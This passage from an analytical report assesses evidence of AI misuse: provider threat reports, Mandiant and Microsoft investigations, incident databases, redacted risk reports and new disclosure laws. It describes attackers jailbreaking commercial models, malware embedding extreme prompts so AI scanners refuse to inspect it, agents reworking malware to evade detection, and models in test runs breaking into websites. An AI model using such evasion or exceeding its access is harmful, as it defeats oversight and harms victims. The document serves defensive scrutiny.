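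The Iranian operation invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets. Anyone could read the articles, but the logs showed that one group of users was behind all seven names and also wrote internal reports with ChatGPT.

Operators have reason to exaggerate when they report to a boss, so their reports should be read carefully. The Russian operators claimed that news outlets had picked up their false stories. OpenAI found some support for this outside its logs, since at least some of the stories had spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. Anthropic was less able to check the reach of a Turkish company's platform for manipulating Malaysian politics. The platform's own dashboard recorded millions of likes and views for one official, but Anthropic says it can't verify those numbers.

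### What happens after the text leaves the provider

Anthropic says it can no longer see an influence operation once it goes live. To judge an operation's reach, it has to look at public posts, news coverage and data from other companies, as everyone else does. Both Anthropic and OpenAI rate reach on the six-category Breakout Scale. Category One operations stay within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure. Anthropic put the radio operation in Category Four and the Iranian one in Category Three. OpenAI put its October Russian case in Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level.

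The amount of text an operation produces is a poor measure of how many people see it. At the forum, OpenAI's investigators described a user who asked ChatGPT for a batch of posts about Ukraine, six of which then appeared on X. One got 155,000 views on an account with about 800,000 followers, and another got 57 views on an account with about 800.

An influence campaign can reach many people without persuading them. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but notes that it is still unclear whether these campaigns change public opinion.

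Outsiders can sometimes check the public parts of a case. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described users, very likely in Russia, who promoted an "expert community" called the International Burke Institute. OpenAI looked at 36 articles linked to experts on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The institute maintained that it was a legitimate think tank. Fortune (2026) then contacted a listed author who had not known that the site was using her name, and found that some of the other experts had died before the institute existed.

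Fortune's findings support what OpenAI wrote about the website. They don't address its claim that the people using ChatGPT were in Russia, which rests largely on data only OpenAI has. OpenAI acknowledged that a handful of real people in Israel may also have represented the institute, and said it could not determine how they were connected to the operators.

### Notable cases and missing totals

Anthropic says the cases in its September report are not typical misuse. The report describes nine influence operations, but this number depends on how many Anthropic found, how many it had time to investigate and how many seemed worth writing up. If a company published twice as many cases the following year, misuse might have doubled, or the company might have hired more investigators.

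To estimate how common misuse is, a reader would need to know how many accounts the company searched, flagged, investigated, and confirmed as misuse, and roughly how many it missed. OpenAI's count of 61 operations can't be converted to a rate without a total to divide it by. The same problem arises even within a single case. Anthropic matched some of Claude's output to stories on Russian state media, but it can't determine what share of those outlets' work involved Claude.

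How providers find cases also affects which ones they publish. Nimmo described an operation that ran what looked like hundreds of social media accounts through OpenAI's API. Its size made it sound frightening but also made it easier to detect. Banning it took the whole operation offline for about ten weeks. People who name their employers in conversation are also easier to catch. A small group that reveals nothing about itself and uses the model sparingly is less likely to appear in a threat report, so the published cases may make threat actors look more careless than they are.

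Differences between companies are hard to interpret for similar reasons. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI's February 2026 report included no cases of people using ChatGPT directly for offensive hacking, while hacking takes up much of Anthropic's September report. Hackers may prefer Claude, since 80% of the accounts in the study by Guru and colleagues had misused Claude Code. The two companies may also have looked for different things or chosen different cases to publish.

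Threat actors often use several models. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) says that in the cases OpenAI reported in October 2025, they typically planned with ChatGPT and carried out the plans with other models. Someone who saw only OpenAI's logs could then think an operation never got past planning. Some operations avoid hosted models altogether. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT*, a summary of a New York Times investigation, describes groups in China, Iran and Israel that used open-source AI to run thousands of autonomous social media bots. If the groups ran the models on their own machines, a model provider's threat report would contain nothing about these operations.

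### The November 2025 espionage report and its critics

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The company said that attackers had used Claude Code against about 30 targets worldwide, and that AI had done 80–90% of the work. Anthropic had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible.

Security specialists objected that they could check little of this. The British researcher Kevin Beaumont complained to CyberScoop that Anthropic had described things attackers could already do with existing tools, and had published no indicators of compromise (traces, such as attackers' server addresses, that other organisations can look for in their own systems). A security consultant quoted by The Stack summed up the report as "90% Flex 10% Value". In PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated'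 cyber espionage campaign*, Dan Tentler, co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted the automation figure and wanted to see logs. SC Media listed the evidence the field normally expects for such a claim, including technical indicators, statements from victims, and confirmation from governments or independent researchers.

Others replied that the case confirmed existing fears about AI-enabled hacking. In later work from Anthropic, Guru and colleagues accept that the group's techniques were ordinary. The group used 30 of them, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk accounts. They argue that the attack was new because an AI agent linked its stages and carried them out with little human help. This is a reasonable answer to Beaumont's point about existing tools, since ordinary techniques can become more dangerous when one person can apply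 them to many victims at once. Guru and colleagues also gave the group the maximum risk score of 100, but that is Anthropic's own rating, so it adds no independent support.

Anthropic's September 2026 report does include indicators of compromise for many of its cases. These help potential victims, but they would not have settled the argument about automation. A company that finds one of the listed addresses in its records has evidence that the attackers were there, but the address looks the same whether a person or a model issued the commands. To check the 80–90% figure, an outsider would need to see the usage logs Tentler asked for.

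That outsider would also need to know what the figure is a percentage of. Suppose a model issues 900 of the 1,000 commands in an attack, while people choose every target and decide what to steal. The attack is 90% automated if we count commands, but not automated at all if we count those decisions. Anthropic wrote in September that people still did much of the work of choosing targets and reviewing results. It also noted that a person directed every step in some of the most serious break-ins.

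### The company's judgement and the company's interests

Some attributions rest on something close to a confession and others are educated guesses, so the wording matters. OpenAI did not attribute its October case in Latin America to a specific threat actor, but said the evidence suggested connections to a Russian organisation called Politology. Anthropic linked the radio manager in the Central African Republic to the same organisation. Links from two companies are stronger evidence than a link from one, but less so if both relied on the same public reporting about Politology or on each other's information.

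Anthropic also warns that the skill behind an attack no longer reliably indicates who carried it out, because AI lets individuals do what once took a well-funded team. The company makes this claim about uplift without a control group. One French-speaking activist in the September report targeted 42 organisations, got inside at least 14 and built a search engine for looking up political opponents. A lone person plausibly could not have done that without AI, but no one can confirm that from the logs.

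OpenAI made a more modest claim about its October cases. Antoniuk quotes the company as finding that the cases closely resembled complex operations from before AI, with AI making some of the work easier. The two companies may not disagree, since Anthropic was writing mainly about hacking and OpenAI about propaganda.

Companies also have a commercial interest in publishing these reports, because an account of a foiled attack advertises both the power of the model and the skill of the people who guard it. In its September report, Anthropic advises readers to buy access to AI only through authorised channels. The advice is sensible, since the report describes fraudulent resellers who stole their customers' passwords, but it also helps Anthropic's sales.

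OpenAI had a more direct stake in the subject of its 2026 report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*. One group of users, probably working for a Chinese technology company, had generated posts in which supposed Americans blamed data centres for higher electricity prices. OpenAI depends on data centres, so it benefits if people associate opposition to them with Beijing. At the forum, its investigators were careful to say that Americans had raised these concerns before the operation began, and that many of the posts got about three views, some probably from the investigators themselves. The host, from OpenAI's global affairs staff, was less careful and wondered aloud whether such campaigns were leading Americans to oppose things that might deliver life-saving cures.

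A threat report can be accurate even though the company publishing it has an interest in the story, but that interest gives the company reasons to choose some cases over others. It may be keen to publish an attack it stopped early and reluctant to publish one it noticed only after months of damage.

### "No misuse found" on the newest models

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that none of its misuse cases involved the Claude Fable or Mythos models, apart from one case of illicit distillation, which means using a model's answers to train another model. In its section on hacking, it made the stronger claim that it had found no malicious activity on these models, and said that safeguards greatly reduce what they will do for a hacker.

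All the hacking and propaganda in the report involved Anthropic's less capable models, so rules covering only the newest models would not have prevented it.

The report doesn't establish that nobody misused the newest models. Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so threat actors had less than three months with it before the reporting period ended. Some may have stayed with older models because those already did what they needed. Others may have used the new ones without Anthropic noticing. The activist who targeted 42 organisations worked for a month entirely with API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the requests were mixed in with those of legitimate users. Another criminal was certainly interested in better models, and tried more than a dozen ways of reaching a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, without success.

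A lack of findings is reassuring only to the extent that Anthropic was likely to notice misuse. Suppose 20 threat actors were using the new models and Anthropic had a 10% chance of catching each one by the end of August. The chance of catching none of them would be 0.9^20, or about 12%, so finding nothing would not be very surprising. If the chance of catching each one were 50%, the chance of missing all 20 would be about one in a million.

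Anthropic could make the statement more informative by having testers pose as threat actors on the new models and publishing what share its investigators caught. If they caught 90% of the testers, and real threat actors were no harder to spot, the chance of missing both of two real threat actors would be only 1%.

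## Evidence from outside the provider

A provider's investigators see an attack through the attacker's requests, while incident responders can examine the compromised machines and any software left on them. The responders' evidence doesn't depend on the provider noticing the attack, so it can reveal misuse that the provider missed or had no chance to log.

### What attackers leave behind

A company that discovers a break-in often hires specialists, such as Google-owned Mandiant, to find out what happened. Investigators collect files and connection records from the affected machines, reconstruct the order of events and look for the attacker's tools. If AI agents carried out part of the attack, the investigators may find the agents' instructions, because agents often read these from ordinary text files.

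Malware can reveal the use of AI more directly. If a program sends requests to a language model while it runs, an analyst who examines its code can find the prompts and the address they go to. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* describes PROMPTSTEAL, which the Russian state group APT28 used against Ukraine. The program sends a language model prompts for one-line Windows commands that steal documents. It was the first malware Google had seen querying a language model in a real operation.

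Attackers sometimes use a victim's own AI tools or API keys, which can make their activity look like the victim's. Mandiant investigated a case where a program called QUIETVAULT used an AI tool on the victim's machine to search for access tokens, which work like passwords. If such a tool relies on a hosted model, the provider may see only a legitimate customer looking for a file. In another case, Anthropic found that criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters had used one victim's stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, while the activity appeared to come from the key's owner.

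Investigators who examine a victim's machine rarely learn about requests the model refused or plans the attacker dropped, because neither leaves a trace there. They also see only the break-ins that somebody noticed.

### Google's reports of September and November 2026

Google can observe both activity on its Gemini models and the attacks investigated by Mandiant, which it owns. The May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* lists Mandiant's investigations, activity on Gemini, and the group's own research as its sources. These support different kinds of claim, so it matters which source is behind each finding. The main cases in the September edition, as the trade press described them, break down by source as follows.

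| Finding | Where the evidence came from | What it established |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal used AI agents to steal thousands of credentials in under six hours | Mandiant's investigation of a break-in | The agents worked against real targets |
| A platform called Recon organised more than 23,800 stolen passwords and keys | An attacker's server, left exposed | Someone had built a working system around AI agents |
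| A China-linked espionage group tried to design an automated hacking framework | The group's use of Gemini | The group wanted such a tool but got no further than trying to build it |
| Malware contained extreme requests about biological and nuclear weapons | Samples of the malware | Attackers were probably trying to make AI security scanners refuse to read the file |

In the six-hour case, the attacker broke into an organisation's cloud account and ran the agents from there. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the attacker built the agents from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions. The agents fixed their own errors and switched between internet addresses without an operator. The traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's addresses. CyberInsider reports that Google found nothing new in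 the hacking techniques and thought the attack mattered because of the agents' speed and independence.

Google found the Chinese group's framework through Gemini's logs. No victim could have reported it, because the framework never reached a target and there was no break-in to investigate. But the group may have continued with another company's model after Google disabled its accounts, and Gemini's logs would not show that.

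In September, Google said it had not seen attackers run an automated system that both discovers unknown flaws and exploits them against real targets. Ten weeks later, its Threat Intelligence Group announced that AI agents had crossed "a significant threshold". Russian-speaking hackers had carried out an attack using a system called exploit_agent. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes the attack as the first of its kind. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) adds that both state groups and criminals were adopting multi-agent systems.

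The two reports conflict less than the headlines suggest. Markovic (2026) explains in *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* that the November system attacked flaws that already had patches. Writing an attack on a published flaw is usually easier than finding an unknown one, and the September statement, as CyberInsider worded it, concerned the harder task. SiliconANGLE's version was broader and said that Google had seen no fully autonomous attacks on real targets. If that version is right, such attacks began between the two reports, or at least Google first saw them then.

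Otto also reports that these tools give up stealth for speed and leave obvious traces. This makes them easier to investigate, but a quieter automated attack could have happened unnoticed before the first one anyone found.

### Models that nobody logs

Outside evidence matters most for open-weight models, since no provider logs the prompts when someone runs one privately. An auditor can still test what the model can do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and look for traces of its use in the world. The tests show what an attacker could do, and the traces show that some attackers have done it, but neither shows how often misuse happens.

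The most useful recent example is UNC6508, a group that Google links to China and to a long campaign against medical, academic and military research institutions. SiliconANGLE reports that the group is suspected of installing open-weight models in cloud accounts it had broken into, which would have kept its prompts away from the monitoring on commercial APIs. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports the same activity without calling it suspected, but the more cautious account is safer to rely on.

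Evidence from malware is firmer when the program names the model it calls. The AI Track's *Threat Actors Manipulating AI to 'Enhance All Stages' of Malicious Attacks*, a secondhand summary of Google's November 2025 findings, lists Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, among the models that at least five malware families were using. A name in the code shows which model the author intended to use, but not how often the malware reached it or whether the answers helped. An auditor also needs to ask where the attacker ran the model, because malware may call a copy of an open-weight model that a hosting company runs, and the host then has logs.

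Sellers' claims are weaker evidence. Criminals advertise AI services as independent, unrestricted models, but Google found that one such service, Xanthorox, relied on jailbroken commercial models. Its customers' requests therefore passed through ordinary providers. Counting these adverts could overstate the size of the market in private models.

Attackers use both commercial and open-weight models, as SecurityBrief Asia reports, but the split between them is unknown, and the known cases are probably unrepresentative. Running a large model in a stolen cloud account uses expensive graphics processors, which can show up on the victim's bill. SecurityBrief US describes a break-in in which the attacker applied for a higher quota of these processors. A criminal who runs a model on a good graphics card at home leaves no cloud bill or quota request to find.

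### One operation seen from both ends

Anthropic's September report includes a case that other companies had investigated from outside. A group with at least one Russian-speaking operator broke into at least three firms that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. It changed the firms' DNS records, which tell a device which server to contact for a web address, to redirect guests' traffic to its own servers. Guests then saw fake prompts that tricked them into installing malware. Anthropic noted that Microsoft had described this method in July 2026.

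Microsoft's *CaptiveCrunch* does match Anthropic's account closely, and where they differ, each mostly supplies what the other lacked.

| | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Who did it | Consistent with public reporting that points to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group | Storm-2945, a part of Midnight Blizzard |
| How they got into the networks | Administrators' credentials at Wi-Fi vendors | Not yet known; similar equipment at many sites suggested a shared service |
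| Malware | For Windows, Android and iOS; one program called CloudSyncSvc | For Windows, with signs of Android; one program posed as "Cloud Sync Service" |
| Effect on antivirus software | Blocked new detection updates | Blocked new detection updates |
| Use of AI | Agents rebuilt the malware when security products detected it | The group changed its malware rapidly; AI "might have" helped write one program |

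Anthropic could see the group building and running the operation, but some of the activity in its logs might have been tests or exaggeration. Microsoft confirmed that the operation reached real hotels by finding compromised networks in several countries and recovering the malware. It also published file hashes and server addresses.

Anthropic's logs, however, contain much more evidence of how the AI was used. Microsoft's technical clue was a program called ChocoShell, which had tidy comments explaining the reason for each piece of code. Language models often write such comments, but some careful programmers do too. From the malware alone, Microsoft could only say that AI might have been involved. Anthropic saw agents check whether security products had detected the malware and modify it until it went undetected, which would explain the rapid changes Microsoft noticed.

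However, the two accounts are not fully independent. Microsoft thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for their help with the investigation. It also says that AI supported a significant portion of the group's operations. If it learned this from Anthropic, then Microsoft's and Anthropic's statements about AI count as only one piece of evidence. This is less of a concern for the files and addresses, because anyone who has them can examine them.

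The security company ReliaQuest provides a more independent check. It published findings on the hotel networks before Microsoft did, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that it found attackers controlling the gateways that guests' devices used for DNS. Its findings agree less with Microsoft's about who was responsible. iTnews' *Russia-linked "Midnight Blizzard" group hijacks hotel wi-fi with CaptiveCrunch* reports that ReliaQuest saw similarities to APT28, a Russian military intelligence group, whereas the American and British governments link Midnight Blizzard to Russia's foreign intelligence service. There is therefore better evidence for what happened than for who did it.

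The match also doesn't show how much AI helped. Midnight Blizzard had been using one of the same sign-in tricks to steal accounts since August 2024, so an investigator could compare its recent and earlier work. But any difference might come from AI, more staff, or the new access to hotel networks.

### Why outside evidence undercounts AI

ChocoShell's author could have deleted the comments in seconds. Most other uses of AI leave even less evidence. A phishing email contains no record of who or what wrote it, and the victim never sees the research that went into choosing a target. In Anthropic's study of banned accounts, attackers got most of the help while preparing, a stage that the victim's machines don't record.

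Investigators can undercount AI-assisted break-ins overall and still attribute some to AI that didn't involve it. In a hypothetical set of 200 break-ins, AI helped with 100. If only 10% of those 100 leave a recognisable trace of AI, investigators will identify 10. If they also mistakenly attribute 5% of the other 100 to AI, perhaps because the code has tidy comments, they will report 15 cases when the true number is 100, and a third of the reported cases will be wrong.

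Experts rely on judgement because there is so little direct evidence. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat group, told ITPro that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". That may well be true, since nearly everyone else who works at a computer uses it, but it is an assumption rather than a measurement. Mandiant did not consider 2025 a year when AI directly caused breaches, and blamed the vast majority of successful intrusions on basic human and organisational failures. Both can be right, because attackers can use AI in intrusions that would have succeeded without it.

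### Seized devices and shared conversations

The police can sometimes recover evidence that isn't on a victim's machine. A suspect's phone or laptop may hold conversations with several chatbots alongside search history and messages, so investigators can see how the suspect's use of AI fitted into their other activity. No single provider has all of these records. If the case goes to trial, some of this material may become public and the defence can challenge it, whereas a company's threat report rarely faces that kind of scrutiny.

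In January 2025, Las Vegas police said that the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel had used ChatGPT to plan it. OpenAI replied that the model had given him information already available on the internet, along with warnings. The police evidence showed that a known person had misused ChatGPT, but not that it gave him abilities he otherwise lacked, because he might have found the same information with a search engine. Court cases also arrive late and cover only people the police identified, which excludes most online fraudsters.

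Researchers can study conversations without a warrant if users donate them. These donations are good evidence about ordinary use but poor evidence about crime. Zaman and Garimella's study of ChatGPT histories had 1,057 donors. If 1 user in 10,000 were a threat actor, a random sample of that size would have only about a 10% chance of including one. The real chance is lower because fraudsters are unlikely to donate conversations that incriminate them.

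Leaks avoid that problem, since the users didn't choose to take part in a study. In August 2025, Forbes reported that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with xAI's chatbot, Grok, because its share button created public web pages. Some included instructions for making drugs and bombs. Outsiders therefore didn't need xAI's cooperation to check that Grok's safeguards had failed. But people had pressed "share" on all of these conversations, perhaps because the answer was funny or shocking, so the proportion of harmful ones is weak evidence about Grok's users in general. Some of the harmful ones may have come from people testing the safeguards. Leaked conversations also raise the same privacy concerns as usage logs, but without a provider controlling who reads them.

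### Incident databases

Incident databases are meant to turn scattered cases into a searchable record. The AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, accepts submissions from anyone, mostly news articles. Editors decide whether an article describes a new incident or belongs with one already on file. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a monitor that instead uses software to find and group news stories about AI incidents.

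Stanford University's 2025 AI Index counted 233 incidents from the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than in 2023. This total includes accidents and faulty systems as well as misuse. By comparison, Anthropic's study covered 832 banned accounts, and the FBI received 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025. These figures count different things over different periods, but the gap is too wide to treat the database as a complete count.

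Most incidents missing from the databases never reach an editor. A company may quietly settle with an extortionist, small frauds seldom make the news, and failed attempts are even less likely to. Journalists write more about famous companies and new kinds of harm, so the hundredth voice-cloning scam may get no coverage even if such scams are becoming more common. As with threat reports, a rise in the number of recorded incidents doesn't necessarily mean more misuse. The databases are much better for learning what kinds of harm have occurred and for finding the original sources.

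Editors also have to decide whether an event involves AI, often with only headlines and a company's statement as evidence.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On October 29, 2026, thieves took $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea. Binance said the hackers had spent months getting into its systems (Slashdot, *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool*, 2026). *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) lists their methods as a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool, and an AI tool that belonged to Binance.

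News reports differed widely on AI's role in the hack. Constantin's headline attributes the hack to the job interview. Landymore's (2026) headline is *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*. Vibe coding means having AI write software from plain-language requests, often with little checking. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, a cybersecurity expert says that Binance's own AI tools became part of the hack, which exposed the risks of fake interviews and of poor security around AI at work.

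An editor could reasonably record the theft as misuse of AI, because the hackers deliberately used an AI system to commit a crime. It could also be recorded as a security failure in an AI product, or as an ordinary con that happened to involve one. Landymore's headline goes further and presents AI as the cause. To justify that, we would need to know whether the hackers could have succeeded without the tool. They had already spent months inside the company's systems, and an engineer's stolen password might have worked just as well.

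The best evidence would be a record of what the hackers had the tool do and which systems it could reach. Binance is the obvious place to look for one, and its own account is the main public source so far. But Binance has a reason to describe the attack as ingenious, since that is less embarrassing than a careless employee. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that the company has rebuilt its systems, so an outside investigator would have to work from whatever copies of the old ones it kept.

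The choice of label greatly affects the statistics. Adding a theft of this size to the nearly $893 million in AI-related losses that people reported to the FBI for 2025 would multiply the total by about eight.

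## Documents and legal duties: what companies disclose

Threat reports and incident databases describe particular cases of misuse. AI companies also regularly publish documents about their models' capabilities and safeguards against misuse. Laws in Europe and California now require some of these documents.

### System cards, risk reports and transparency reports

System cards mostly cover tests run before a model's release, such as uplift trials and measurements of refusal rates. A risk report covers all of a company's main models at a given date and argues for a conclusion about how dangerous they are. A transparency report gives figures on what the company did over some period, such as how many accounts it banned.

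System cards are most useful when they list the kinds of misuse the company considered. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds that companies have adopted system cards unevenly and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. If a card doesn't mention voice-cloning scams, a reader can't tell whether the company tested for them and found nothing or never considered them.

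Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on August 14, is one of the most detailed documents of its kind, with 186 pages covering the period up to July 15. It focuses on models that act against their developers' intentions, AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds it odd that hacking is not among them. Fraud and ordinary extortion are missing too, because Anthropic reserves these reports for catastrophic risks and handles other misuse through its usage policy. A regulator interested in scams would learn more from Anthropic's threat reports.

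Readers can check some of Anthropic's reasoning about biological weapons. According to thezvi, Anthropic gives each well-resourced threat actor a 1–10% chance of trying to develop an unprecedentedly dangerous biological weapon, each attempt a 1–10% chance of success, and each successful weapon a 5–20% chance of being used in a decade. Multiplying the highest figures gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 1 in 500, and multiplying the lowest gives 1 in 200,000. Anthropic's overall estimates run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, ten times higher at both ends, which would fit about ten such threat actors.

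A reader can work out that the number of threat actors matters a great deal and ask where that number came from. The percentages are much harder to check because they are mostly judgements. thezvi thinks several are too low.

The report also discloses failures that outsiders could hardly have discovered. In one, a few contractors found a way to get an API key for Claude Mythos Preview and could use the model without restrictions. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. But it describes the failures in the report as only a "representative sample", so readers can't tell how many there were or whether the report includes the worst ones.

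Transparency reports, by contrast, give totals but few details. Anthropic publishes one under the EU's Digital Services Act for some features of its Claude website, covering content moderation, enforcement and complaints. The first report covers May to December 2025. These totals can help readers check whether a company enforces its rules at all but, like the counts in threat reports, they can't show whether misuse is growing.

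### What redaction removes

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives four main reasons for removing text from a risk report: legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. Anthropic promises to disclose every redaction and to try to justify each one briefly, but warns that many justifications will be very general. Anthropic (2026) still listed this version as current on December 2.

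Some redactions reveal more than others. The contents list of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report includes an entry that reads only "[Appendix redacted]", so Anthropic removed even the title. For all the redactions in a separate February report on sabotage, Anthropic gave the same explanation, that it had removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse or was too commercially sensitive for the public benefit to justify publishing it. Readers can't tell which reason applies to which redaction. The difference matters because a regulator might accept the removal of a recipe that could be misused, but still want to challenge the removal of a price or training method.

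The August report seems to leave out information about how well Anthropic's automated monitoring of its own internal model use performs. The report includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, from which thezvi concludes that Anthropic completely removed something from the section on the monitoring's performance. Details of what a monitor misses could help people evade it, but readers need them to judge whether the monitoring works.

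A company can often keep a method secret and still publish the result. For example, it could report that its monitor missed 12 of 200 simulated attacks without describing the attacks. Readers would have to trust that the attacks were realistic, but they would at least know the miss rate.

People who have read an unredacted report can tell the public whether the redactions matter. Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, and sometimes with outside reviewers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of a report METR reviewed earlier, and on answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark where its conclusions relied on nonpublic evidence, so readers know which ones they can't check.

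For the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review but did neither. The review covers models that misbehave on their own, so it doesn't help readers assess the redactions on misuse.

Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only if a report is "significantly redacted" and covers a model that can automate AI research. Heavy redaction of the section on biological weapons therefore doesn't trigger a review by itself. Senior figures at Anthropic, its board or the trust that helps govern the company decide whether the redactions are significant. The trust can ask for a review at any time, but thezvi notes that it did not for the August report.

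When a full review takes place, the reviewers have to say whether they accept the stated reasons for the redactions, whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance, and whether any redactions are relevant to the reviewers' disagreements with Anthropic. This would help readers who can't see the redacted text.

### Why a published policy is weak evidence

A company can describe a real safeguard that doesn't cover everyone. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers were off for contractors from May 2025, when the company released its first models with them, until April 2026. Someone who read about the classifiers during that time and tested them from a customer account would have found them working and could not have known about this gap.

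A policy can also apply to everyone and still achieve little. Suppose a provider promises that when it catches an account helping extortionists, it will ban that account within a day. If 100 accounts are helping extortionists and the provider catches 5 and bans them within hours, it can truthfully report that it kept its promise every time, while the other 95 carry on.

Anthropic plans to commission a roughly annual review of whether it follows its scaling policy, but the review will examine procedures, not outcomes. Such a review could confirm that the five accounts were banned promptly without anyone looking for the other 95.

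Anthropic was also slow to notice another failure. During 141,006 test runs, its models had unintended access to the internet, and in three incidents they broke into real websites. According to thezvi, Anthropic discovered this only when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. This was not misuse, because nobody had told the models to attack anyone. But Anthropic argues in its risk report that its monitoring would probably catch a model doing serious harm, and thezvi reasonably asks whether the company would notice.

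To show that a safeguard works, a company would have to publish how often the safeguard catches known examples of misuse, how the company chose those examples, and what share of its traffic the safeguard covers.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compares what 13 companies disclose about their foundation models, which are large general models on which companies build many products. The Index has 100 indicators, each a question about whether a company publishes a particular piece of information. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build the model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects after release.

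For Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), researchers asked companies to submit reports about their main models. Seven did, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. The researchers compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, using AI agents to help search for information and checking everything the agents found. They then scored the companies, which could clarify their practices and improve their disclosures.

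The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, so the scores partly reflect how much effort each company put into participating.

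Several indicators relate directly to misuse. Five cover usage data, including how much people use the model, what they use it for and how long the company keeps their data. Seven cover monitoring after release, including whether the company discloses misuse incidents and whether it promises not to sue researchers who test its models in good faith. Another covers whether the company publishes statistics on how often it enforces its usage rules.

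Usage data was one of the four topics companies disclosed least about, along with training data, computing power and the model's effects on society. Wan and colleagues don't expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of these topics. Even well-known companies differed on the basics of monitoring. Anthropic earned nearly every monitoring point that OpenAI did, but only OpenAI earned the points for a programme that pays people to report flaws and for its policy on keeping and deleting data. Anthropic has since published detailed retention terms for its most capable models.

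A company earns a point on the Index for publishing information, regardless of how good the underlying practice is. IBM's score of 95 doesn't mean that its models are harder for criminals to misuse. The Index is more useful for finding what a company has not disclosed, which gives an auditor a list of questions to ask. The latest edition, from December 2025, scored models such as o3 and Grok 3, which newer ones have long since replaced.

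The average score was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, but neither is directly comparable with the 2025 score. Much of the rise in 2024 came from letting companies submit new information for the first time. For 2025, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) replaced many indicators, made several indicators stricter, and added the topic of monitoring after release. But some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

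### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, normally those trained with more than 10^25 calculations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes how to meet those duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act binds companies either way. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and their heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. New York amended its act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's. The New York act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so in December 2026 only the European and Californian rules are in force.

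| | EU: AI Act and Code | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties since August 2025; the Commission's enforcement powers since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From January 1, 2027 |
| What a company must report | Serious incidents involving its model | "Critical safety incidents", including harm from a catastrophic risk | Much the same as in California |
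| To whom | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| How fast | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| What is public | Summaries of safety plans and model reports, where needed to manage the risk | Safety plans; a report with each new model; yearly anonymised summaries of incidents from 2027 | Safety plans; a report with each new model; a yearly report from the new office |
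| Can the authority examine the model or logs? | It can test the model and demand information, which could include logs | The law gives no specific power to do either | The law gives no specific power to do either |
| Must a provider report the extortion case below? | Probably, within 5 days under the Code | Probably not | Probably not |

Suppose a provider discovers that a criminal group used its model to break into a dozen companies. The group stole customer records and demanded money not to publish them. The victims lost $20 million in total, and nobody was hurt.

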